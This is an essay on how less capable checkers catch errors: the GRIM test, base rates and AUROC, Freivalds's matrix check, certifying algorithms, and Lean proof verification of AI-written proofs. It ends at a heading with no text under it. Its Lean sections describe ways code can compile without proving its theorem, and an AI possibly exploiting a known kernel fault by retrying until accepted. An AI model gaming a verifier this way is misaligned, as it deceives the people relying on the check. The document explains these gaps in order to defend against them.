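# Which errors can a less capable checker catch without understanding the task?

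## Checking an answer without being able to produce it

People can sometimes find errors in work that they could not have done themselves. The GRIM test, an arithmetic check on averages in published research, is a clear example. Psychologists often ask people to answer a question by picking a whole number on a scale, say from 1 to 7, and then report the average. Suppose an article reports that 28 people answered such a question, with a mean of 5.19. Their answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean that rounds to 5.18, and a total of 146 gives one that rounds to 5.21. No set of 28 answers can therefore have a mean of 5.19, so something in the article is wrong. Anyone with a calculator can find this error without knowing any psychology.

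*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced the method with a made-up experiment on whether drinking Kool-Aid strengthens the belief that pigs can fly. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". A checker multiplies the reported mean by the number of people, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the number of people again, and compares the result with the reported mean. With 52 people and a reported mean of 6.28, the product is 326.56, which rounds to 327. Dividing 327 by 52 gives 6.29, so the reported mean fails the test.

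Brown and Heathers then tried the test on 260 articles published between 2011 and 2015 in three leading psychology journals. They excluded most of them, usually because the articles reported no suitable whole-number data or because the samples were too large. Of the 71 that remained, 36 contained at least one impossible mean. Brown and Heathers requested the data behind the 21 more serious cases. They received data for eight articles and enough detail to settle the matter for a ninth. All nine contained reporting errors, and eight had errors of the kind the test is designed to catch. The causes were mostly mundane, such as a misreported sample size or a spreadsheet formula that included the wrong cells. The published version of *The GRIM Test* reports that three articles needed extensive corrections.

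The nine-out-of-nine result is weak evidence about a single odd mean in an otherwise tidy article, because these nine came from the articles with the worst results and the data for the other twelve never arrived. The result also doesn't cover the wrong means that passed.

How many wrong means pass depends on the sample size. A mean with two decimal places can end in 100 ways, from .00 to .99, and a group of N people can produce only about N of those endings. With 28 people, roughly 72 of the 100 endings are impossible, so a randomly mistyped mean would fail about 72% of the time. With 75 people, it would fail 25% of the time. With 100 people, the test is useless because a whole-number total can produce any two-decimal mean. For example, a total of 347 gives a mean of 3.47. The test is more likely to catch at least one error when an article contains several. If six means from groups of 75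 are all random numbers, the chance that all six pass is about 18%.

The test can also flag a correct mean as impossible. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) recounts a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic treated each participant's attractiveness score as one whole number and found several impossible means. The experimenters replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which makes the possible means two or three times as dense, so some of the flagged values were possible after all. Besides a calculator, then, the checker needs to know how the researchers built the score and how many people contributed to it. A careful outsider can usually get this information from the article.

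Researchers now use GRIM as a routine screen. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a 2026 systematic review, applied it to 11 animal studies and found possible inconsistencies in seven, though leaving those seven out did not materially change the pooled estimates. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, warn that an anomaly of this sort shows only that there might have been misconduct.

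### What the checker lacks, and what can replace it

A checker is a person, program or model that accepts or rejects an answer produced by something else. Task competence is the ability to produce a correct answer. The reader with the calculator lacks task competence. They could not have run the experiment, and after the test they still do not know what the mean was. GRIM can be called a plausibility check because it examines the form of an answer without working out the right one. Other plausibility checks test whether the things mentioned in an answer exist, whether several answers agree, or whether the question was of a familiar type.

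A weak checker may lack computing power, knowledge or skill. A laptop cannot repeat a calculation that took a data centre a week, even if its owner knows exactly how the calculation works. A court clerk who has never studied patent law lacks knowledge, but can still look up whether a patent case exists. A club chess player knows the same rules as a grandmaster but lacks the skill to beat one. More time would help the laptop and a library would help the clerk, but neither would help the chess player much.

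Something has to stand in for the missing competence. There are five main candidates:

- A rule that every right answer obeys. Whole-number answers have whole-number totals; the money entering a transaction equals the money leaving it.
- A list of what exists, such as a catalogue of published papers, in which an invented reference will not appear.
- Agreement between answers. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 55% chance of losing, one of the figures is wrong, and nobody needs to follow politics to see it.
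- A record of past inputs. A program that learned to read road signs from European photographs deserves some suspicion when it meets a Japanese sign, whatever its answer.
- A certificate, meaning extra evidence that comes with an answer and makes it easy to check. Finding out that 8,051 is not a prime number takes some searching. Multiplying 83 by 97 to confirm it takes a minute.

All but the last of these checks usually let some wrong answers pass. If the article about the 28 people had reported a mean of 5.18, the figure would have passed GRIM even if the true mean was 3.

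In each of these examples, the checker relies on a competent person who did the difficult part earlier, and any mistakes in that work carry over. Brown and Heathers had to work out how rounding limits the possible means before anyone else could apply the rule without thinking. Librarians compiled the catalogue. Somebody who understood arithmetic knew that a pair of factors settles the question about 8,051. In *Automation and Validation* (2025), John D. Cook describes looking into collision-avoidance software during some work for Amazon's drone programme. The software came with a mathematical proof of correctness, but the guarantee held only for two objects flying at precisely constant velocity at precisely the same altitude. The proof could have been checked without error, because the weakness was in the specification, the precise statement of what a correct result must satisfy, which people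 had written.

Checking whether answers agree requires the least from a designer, because two contradictory statements cannot both be true, whatever the subject. Someone still has to decide which answers should agree.

### Why errors by language models look right

Many of the answers that people now want to check come from language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes a second stage of training in which developers shape the model to follow instructions and be helpful, typically using human feedback. The model still works by continuing a text in a likely way, and it doesn't look anything up unless someone connects it to a search engine or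 a database.

A hallucination is a fluent, false statement from such a model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Each of the three dates is well formed, and no rule about dates would exclude any of them. (A checker who has never heard of Kalai can still tell that at least two are wrong.)

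*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) bases its explanation on what text contains. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur millions of times, so a model learns them and rarely makes mistakes. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If it appears once in the training text, or never, the model has nothing to generalise from, but it has seen enough other birthdays to produce a plausible one. In the paper's simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It makes few mistakes on the capitals of countries, which all appear many times.

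The second stage of training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does. But according to the same account, most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question in a test of factual knowledge and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

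Clumsy prose and bad spelling used to give a checker an easy, if unfair, sign of careless work, but language models have mostly removed that sign. Cook calls their output "plausible by construction". The tone of an answer doesn't reveal much either. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models (models whose developers publish the files needed to run them) 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might".

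### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A miss is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a false alarm is a correct answer that it rejects. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Neither rate depends on the base rate, which is the share of all answers that are wrong before any checking.

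Suppose 100 of 2,000 answers are wrong, a base rate of 5%. The check catches 60% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 60 | 40 (misses) | 100 |
| Correct answers | 95 (false alarms) | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 155 | 1,845 | 2,000 |

Only 60 of the 155 alarms are real, or 39%. Among the accepted answers, 40 of 1,845 are wrong, so the error rate has fallen from 5% to 2.2%. Whether that makes it a good check depends on how it is used. For someone who wants a set of answers with fewer errors and can discard some answers, the check more than halves the error rate. Someone who must investigate every alarm will find nothing wrong in most of them, and if each alarm accuses a person of something, 95 of the 155 people are wrongly accused.

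With a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The share of the check's alarms that are real depends heavily on *b*. If half of the 2,000 answers were wrong, the check would raise 600 real alarms and 50 false ones, so 92% of its alarms would be real. If only 20 were wrong, it would raise 12 real alarms and 99 false ones, so 11% would be real.

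Figures like the last one occur in practice. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested software that looks for invented references in scientific papers. The best independent tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 48% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones. If 2% of references were bad, which the researchers regard as realistic for a conference, about 16% of its flags would be correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the bad references but also flagged 70% of the good ones, so fewer than one in 35 of its flags would be correct at the same rate.

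Many checkers score how suspect each answer is and let the user choose the threshold for an alarm. Raising the threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed errors. To compare checkers without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC). This is the chance that a checker scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect checker gets 1. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), a detector called RadFlag got 0.37 on one medical model, so it tended to score right answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

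The check in the table gives only a yes or no, but we can still calculate its AUROC. If we draw one wrong answer and one right answer at random, the check flags only the wrong one with probability 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%. In 2% of draws it flags only the right one. In the other 41% it flags both or neither, and by convention these ties count half, which brings the AUROC to 0.775. When Sadi and colleagues used hedging as the sign of a wrong answer, they got an AUROC of 0.56, so trusting answers that sound confident is only slightly better than choosing at random.

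AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a checker can keep the same AUROC while its alarms become mostly false as errors get rarer. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes this point about tools that predict which defendants will commit violence after release. With an AUROC of about 0.70, roughly 70% of "high-risk" flags are right if half the defendants go on to commit violence, but only about 25% are right if a tenth do, and about 10% if 3% do. Estimating how many alarms will be real requires the base rate, along with the detection and false-alarm rates at the threshold in use.

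## A matrix product checked faster than it can be computed

Some checks never reject a correct answer, and the user can make them miss errors as rarely as needed. The standard example checks the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Software for graphics, engineering and machine learning spends much of its time multiplying matrices. To find the number in row *i* and column *j* of the product *AB*, a program multiplies each number in row *i* of *A* by its counterpart in column *j* of *B* and adds the results.

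Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top left number of the product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the full product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the matrices have *n* rows and *n* columns, the product contains *n*² numbers and each takes *n* multiplications, so the total is *n*³ multiplications, or a billion when *n* = 1,000.

Now suppose a program returns a matrix *C* with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to test *C* without working out *AB*. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, include it in their survey of programs that justify their answers. It goes like this:

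1. Pick a random column *r* of *n* numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal chance.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result. This gives *A*(*Br*).
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. If the two results differ anywhere, reject *C*. If they agree, accept it or try again with a new *r*.

The order of multiplication makes no difference to the result, so *A*(*Br*) is the same as (*AB*)*r*. If *C* is right, the two columns always agree, and the false-alarm rate is zero. With *r* = (1, 1), *Br* is (11, 15) and *A*(*Br*) is (41, 93), while *Cr* is (41, 94). The check has caught the error. There are only four possible choices of *r* here, and two of them work:

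| *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | miss |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | miss |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

A wrong *C* passes this check at most half the time, however large the matrices. *Randomized Algorithms* (Etessami, 2023) proves this using the difference *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero number *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. The error escapes only if *Dr* is zero in every place. If the *j*th number of *r* is chosen last, the rest of row *i* has already contributed some fixed total *s* to place *i* of *Dr*. That place is then *s* if the last choice is 0, and *s* + *d* if it is 1. These can't both be zero, so at least one of the two equally likely choices exposes the error.

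Each round therefore catches a wrong product with probability at least 1/2. The rounds are independent, so *k* rounds all miss it with probability at most 1/2^*k*, which is less than one in a million for twenty rounds.

A round takes about 3*n*² multiplications, because it multiplies a matrix by a column three times. For *n* = 1,000 that is 3 million, so twenty rounds take 60 million, or 6% of the billion that the ordinary product needs. The check doesn't help in the two-by-two example, where one round takes 12 multiplications and the product takes 8. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) puts the fastest known way of computing the product at roughly *n*^2.37 steps, though Etessami cautions that such methods are very involved and carry large constant factors that this estimate leaves out. The check still takes fewer steps, and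 about as few as any check could, since reading the matrices already takes *n*² steps.

With the computation that one round of Freivalds's method takes at *n* = 1,000, a checker could instead recompute 3,000 of the product's million numbers and compare them with the given ones. If only one number were wrong, this would find it 0.3% of the time, while the round would find it at least 50% of the time.

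The checker must choose *r* at random, and whoever produced *C* must not know it in advance. A checker that always used (1, 1) would compare only row totals, and would accept an incorrect product with the rows (18, 23) and (43, 50). Researchers have tried for decades to remove the randomness. Bennett and colleagues found a way to check without it, faster than multiplying, when only a limited number of entries can be wrong. In 2024 they still described a fast non-random check for all matrices as out of reach.

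Etessami's proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers usually round, so the two columns can differ slightly even when *C* is right. A practical checker has to ignore small differences, so it misses errors of the same size as the rounding. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Mascagni, Ji and Li, 2017) draws the numbers in *r* from a bell curve instead, and proposes the method for catching hardware faults in numerical work.

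### What counts as a program checker

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, turned the idea into a general theory. Their program checker receives one question and a program *P* that is supposed to answer it. The checker may run *P* as often as it needs, on other questions too. Whatever *P* is, two things must hold:

- If *P* is right on every question, the checker outputs "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^*k*.
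- If *P* is wrong on this question, the checker outputs "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^*k*.

The user chooses *k*. If *P* is right on this question but wrong on others, either output is acceptable.

The definition so far would let anyone "check" a program by running a correct one and comparing the answers, as Kompella and Adleman (1991) point out in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*. To rule this out, the checker must be much faster than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time spent running *P*. Specifically, its running time as a fraction of the solver's must shrink towards zero as the questions get larger. A checker that meets this requirement doesn't have time to solve the problem itself. Collberg and Proebsting (2000), in *AlgoVista*, say the requirement also forces the checker to use a different method, which makes it less likely to repeat the program's mistakes.

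Kompella and Adleman's own checker shows why it helps to run *P* on other questions. It tests programs that raise a number *a* to a huge power *b* and keep the remainder after dividing by a third number, a step that much encryption relies on. The checker avoids computing large powers itself by picking a random *f*, running the program to get *a*^*b*, *a*^*f* and *a*^(*b*+*f*), and testing whether the first two results multiply to the third, again keeping only the remainder.

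However, a program that always returned 1 would pass this test, so the checker first confirms that *P* is right for most exponents. It starts with exponents small enough to compute directly, then uses the results at each size to test the next. The fastest known method for computing the answer needs a number of multiplications proportional to the number of binary digits in the exponent. The checker's number is proportional only to the logarithm of that length, which is 11 for a 2,048-digit exponent, though with a larger constant.

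### The Pentium division fault

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, sometimes divided wrongly because five entries were missing from a built-in table it used for division, according to *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 2005). On random numbers at the usual precision, about one division in 9 billion came out wrong. Intel called this "an extremely minor technical problem" but, after weeks of bad publicity, agreed to replace everyone's faulty chips (*Intel's $475 million error*, 2024).

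Thomas Nicely, a number theorist, had come across the fault while studying prime numbers. According to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, his program also calculated some values that mathematicians already knew, such as how many primes there are up to a given number. On 13 June 1994 one of these disagreed with the published figure. The mismatch did not show where the error was. Nicely searched 3,000 lines of code, found an unrelated bug in the compiler (the software that translates code for the chip), and blamed that for a while before turning to the processor.

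Checking each division would have identified the Pentium's fault directly. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give about 1.33382, but a faulty Pentium gave about 1.33374. Multiplying that answer by 3,145,727 gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too small. Pratt estimated that a chip continuously dividing random numbers would make such an error about every 75 minutes, so a tester who checked every answer by multiplication could have expected to find one within hours.

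Blum and Wasserman (1996), in *Reflections on the Pentium Division Bug*, proposed building such checks into the chip permanently. They specified checkers for multiplication and division, and "correctors" that would repair wrong results whatever the cause.

A corrector has to get a right answer out of faulty hardware. McConnell and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that adds most pairs of numbers correctly but fails on a few. To add *x* and *y*, the corrector picks a random *r*, has the machine compute *x* + *r* and *y* − *r*, and then has it add the two results. The *r* cancels, leaving *x* + *y*. The machine has done three additions on randomized numbers, and probably none of them is a pair it gets wrong.

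Multiplying back assumes that the chip multiplies correctly, so multiplication needs a checker too. One such check, casting out nines, appears in al-Khwarizmi's ninth-century book on algebra. It adds up the digits of each number, repeating until a single digit is left. For 123 × 456 = 56,088, the two factors both give 6, and 6 × 6 = 36 gives 9. The digits of 56,088 also give 9, so the answer passes. A wrong answer of 56,098 would give 1 and fail. But 56,880, with two digits swapped, also passes, because reordering digits never changes their sum. The digit sum is in effect the remainder after dividing by nine. McConnell and colleagues show that replacing nine with a random prime from a large enough range makes the chance of missing any given error as small as desired.

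### Answers that come with a certificate

A certifying algorithm makes the checker's work easier by supplying a certificate with every answer. Suppose a host has two tables and a list of pairs of guests who refuse to sit together, and wants to know whether everyone can be seated. The guests form a graph, with a point for each guest and a line between each pair on the list. The question is whether the graph is bipartite, meaning that each point can be given one of two colours so that every line joins points of different colours.

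Suppose a host asks a program whether the guests can be seated at two tables so that no two who have quarrelled share a table. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the host has to trust the answer. A certifying program that answers "yes" also supplies the seating plan, which the host can check against the list of quarrels. If it answers "no", it supplies an odd cycle, for example five guests in a ring, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. If the first guest sits at table one, the second must sit at table two, the third at table one, the fourth at table two and the fifth at table one, which puts the fifth with the first despite their quarrel. The host only has to confirm that the five quarrels are on the list.

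Finding the certificate takes little extra work. The program seats one guest, puts everyone who has quarrelled with that guest at the other table, and repeats this for each guest it seats, noting which guest determined each placement. If two guests who have quarrelled end up at the same table, tracing both placements back to where they meet produces the odd cycle.

The host needs to understand why an odd cycle rules out a seating plan. Only the program's designer needs to know that every impossible guest list contains an odd cycle, which is harder to see but guarantees that a certificate will always exist.

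Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this principle after an embarrassing error in LEDA, their library of algorithms, according to *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011). One LEDA program decided whether a graph could be drawn without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, together with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The program supplied a drawing with each "yes" but nothing with a "no", so nobody could have checked that answer. Mehlhorn and Näher fixed the bug and made the program support each "no" by identifying in the graph one of two small patterns that can't be drawn without a crossing.

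A checker can also be wrong. A published LEDA checker for a program that pairs up as many people as possible did not test whether anyone appeared in two pairs. Alkassar and colleagues later rewrote the checker and used proof software to show that the new version was correct, which is far easier than proving that the pairing program is correct.

Gyurova (2015), in *Efficient and Proven Verification of Unreliable Hardware Executions of Classic Algorithms*, describes a similar gap in checks on sorting. Most programmers remember to test that the output is in order but forget to test that it contains the same numbers as the input. A checker with this gap would accept 1, 2, 4 as the sorted version of 1, 5, 2. Gyurova ran programs on computers pushed beyond their rated speed and checked the results on a slower, reliable machine. Most of the sorting errors were ones this checker would miss. The arrangement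 worked well with complete checkers. At practical sizes, checking a sorted list was about 35 times faster than sorting it, and checking the solution to a set of linear equations was about 10,000 times faster than finding it.

### Where certificates run out

These checks cannot detect a mistake in the question. If someone types 3 instead of 2 into matrix *A*, the program correctly multiplies the wrong matrices, and Freivalds's method accepts the result every time. Someone also has to know a suitable identity or certificate beforehand. Freivalds's method works because *A*(*Br*) = (*AB*)*r*, but there is no comparable equation for a summary of a novel. The guarantee also doesn't extend to a language model that reads the answer and judges whether it looks right.

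Even precise mathematical questions can lack a convenient certificate. Anyone can add up the length of a route through a list of cities, but Collberg and Proebsting note that confirming that no shorter route exists seems to be about as hard as finding the shortest one. Confirmation is sometimes possible. McConnell and colleagues cite a route through 85,900 cities that researchers proved optimal by dividing all possible routes into groups and showing that no group contained a shorter one.

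The satisfiability problem has the same lopsidedness in a simpler form. It asks whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true. Take

(*x* or *y*) and (*x* or not *y*) and (not *x* or *y*).

The answer is yes, and the certificate is "*x* and *y* are both true", which anyone can confirm by substitution. If we add a fourth condition, (not *x* or not *y*), no choice works, and no single choice is enough to show this. With two variables a checker can try all four combinations, but with 100 variables there are about 10^30.

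A proof can still certify a "no". Here the first two conditions force *x* to be true, because one of them requires it whatever *y* is, and the last two force *x* to be false. Software can check such a proof step by step, but the number of steps may grow exponentially with the size of the formula. Some researchers suspect that no other kind of certificate would do much better. Bennett and colleagues use the hypothesis that certifying a "no" for *n* variables can take nearly 2^*n* steps in the worst case, almost as many as trying every combination. Gyurova checked only the "yes" answers, because producing or checking a proof of "no" often took longer than solving the problem.

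Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that its "yes" answers have certificates that are quick to check, and that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem with that property. As of 2026, it still appears to be an open question whether any NP-complete problem has a program checker in Blum and Kannan's sense. If a program answers "yes", the checker can set *x* to true, ask again, and continue one variable at a time until it has a full set of values to substitute. The obstacle is again the "no", which the checker can't test this way.

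Micali showed in *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) that a weaker guarantee would avoid this problem. Under an unproven assumption about cryptography, every computation has a short certificate that is quick to check, even when the answer is "no", and programs for NP-complete problems become checkable in a broader sense than Blum's. False answers may also have such certificates, but finding one would take an impractical amount of computing.

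## Mathematical proofs checked by software that knows no mathematics

A mathematical proof works like a certificate, but normally only an expert can check it. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which Wiles spent a year trying to close, according to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, by the AI company Anthropic. Someone without long training in number theory could hardly have asked that question.

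A program can check a proof if someone first writes it out in full. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a formal proof, from about a century ago. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom from a fixed set or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, "A" and "A implies B". A program can check such a list just by comparing patterns of symbols. Proofs in journals leave out most of these steps because expert readers can fill them in.

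A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the proofs. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) emphasise that only the kernel has to be trusted. It applies the same checks whether a proof comes from a professor, a student or an unreliable language model.

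### What the kernel looks at

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement to be proved. For any two statements P and Q, if `h` is a proof of "P and Q", then "Q and P" is true. Everything after `:=` is the proof, which joins the second half of `h`, a proof of Q, with the first half, a proof of P, in that order.

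The kernel has one rule for splitting a proof of "P and Q" and another for joining two proofs. It checks that the proof uses both rules correctly and that the result matches the statement. If the author had written `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, Lean would have rejected the proof, because the first position needs a proof of Q and `h.1` proves P. The check is the same whatever P and Q are. The theorem's name doesn't affect it either, so this theorem would still pass if it were called `riemann_hypothesis`.

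Definitions matter more than names. The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is a single word, `rfl`, which tells the kernel that both sides come to the same thing once it works out the definitions. The following also passes:

```
def five : Nat := 4
theorem surprise : 2 + 2 = five := rfl
```

Every step is valid, but anyone who reads only the second line and takes `five` to mean 5 will believe that Lean has verified a false statement.

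The kernel relies on the competence of the logicians who chose its rules. They could not prove, without assuming anything, that the rules never produce a contradiction, but mathematicians can compare the rules with ones they already trust. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) notes that Lean's rules are free of contradiction if and only if standard set theory with an extra assumption about very large infinite sets is too. The paper also shows that the two systems prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

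### Proofs too long for anyone to read

Writing formal proofs used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines, according to Hales, who led the work. In August 2026 a team of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. People occasionally set priorities, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

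To reach that line, the agents stated and proved 29,511 theorems. They usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones. This saved effort, but the final result didn't depend on it. If an intermediate theorem is false, the kernel will not accept a proof of it. If it is true but differs from what its author intended, later steps can use only what was actually proved. To know what the 13 million lines prove, a reader therefore needs to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, here those of whole numbers, addition and powers.

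Two months later the company Axiom Math completed a larger project, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

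Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that their work exposed a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the key steps, and that they avoided it by taking another route. According to Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, the theorem was true but its proof was wrong. Human readers can pass over a faulty step when they already believe the conclusion. The kernel rejects a proof with a missing step, so whoever is formalising the proof has to repair it or find another.

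### Compiling, cheating and faults in the kernel

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask when someone announces that Lean has checked a proof. They appear in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the statement in Lean match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
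4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Software can do most of the work on every question except the first.

Compiling a proof means having Lean process all its files, which can be difficult when the proof is very long. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, he declined to vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. He first isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His computer ran out of memory, but he got the code to compile on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

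Correct proofs sometimes fail to compile. Artificial Wasteland, a website written by instances of a language model, asked Buzzard's questions about the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Its report, *The Footprint Moved*, found that two no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean because the language had changed. Both compiled again after repairs that didn't change the statements they prove. These false alarms did little harm, because a file that fails to compile gets attention straight away.

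Lean code can compile without proving its theorem. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which is useful in drafts, and lets anyone add an axiom. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested seven tiny files that all compiled. One was a genuine proof that 2 + 2 = 4, and the other six were misleading. Two relied on placeholders or extra axioms, and a Lean command that lists a theorem's axioms reveals these. One made Lean skip the kernel, and running the kernel afterwards exposed it. The other three used misleading definitions, like `five` above. Every kernel accepted those, and only reading the statement and definitions caught them.

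A tool called comparator automates much of this. The user writes the intended statement in one file, and the prover submits a proof in another. According to comparator's page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, a successful run guarantees that the submission proves the same statement, uses only axioms on a permitted list and passes the kernel. This assumes that the kernel is correct and that the submitted code can't escape the isolated environment it runs in. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including any AI-generated proof that hasn't been reviewed. The Fermat proof passed. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and its statement matches the one already in Mathlib.

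The question about kernel bugs became urgent in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception.

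The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a programming error. So did nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, because the version in use had a separate error. Three days later another programmer reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which every statement follows. De Moura (2026) writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of that report. The error was in the program, not in the rules it was supposed to apply.

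Lawrence Paulson, who helped to build the rival proof assistant Isabelle, blames Lean's design in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle's developers derive many features from a few basic axioms, so mistakes in those features cannot lead to contradictions. Paulson also doubts the value of a second checker, and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed.

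De Moura supplied some evidence on the other side two days later. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI system to search Lean's kernel for further mistakes and found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This suggests that a second kernel is worth having, because a false proof can get past both only if each has a fault. It doesn't answer Paulson's point about size.

However, a false proof need not hit a kernel fault by chance, because a kernel is a fixed program that anyone can study. Freivalds's method for matrices avoids this problem by choosing numbers that nobody can predict. The fault in nanoda was already public when the false disproof appeared. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the fault. A mathematician who makes a slip will almost never trigger a kernel fault, but a system that keeps trying until the kernel accepts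 something might find one. How often a kernel misses errors therefore depends partly on who writes the proofs.

In September, after the July fault, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another, since patched, that let Lean accept a very short false proof of the theorem. By October, Lean shipped with four additional kernels, and one command now runs them all on a project.

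One of the kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent and doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk from compiler faults, the developers made a second version in Rust and proved that it follows the same checking method. A compiler fault would now have to affect both languages in the same way to go unnoticed. Running all the kernels is practical for most projects, since con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

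A proof that compiles and passes comparator and several current kernels is very unlikely to contain an invalid inference. None of these checks can detect that a formal statement doesn't express the intended claim.

### Whether the statement is the intended one

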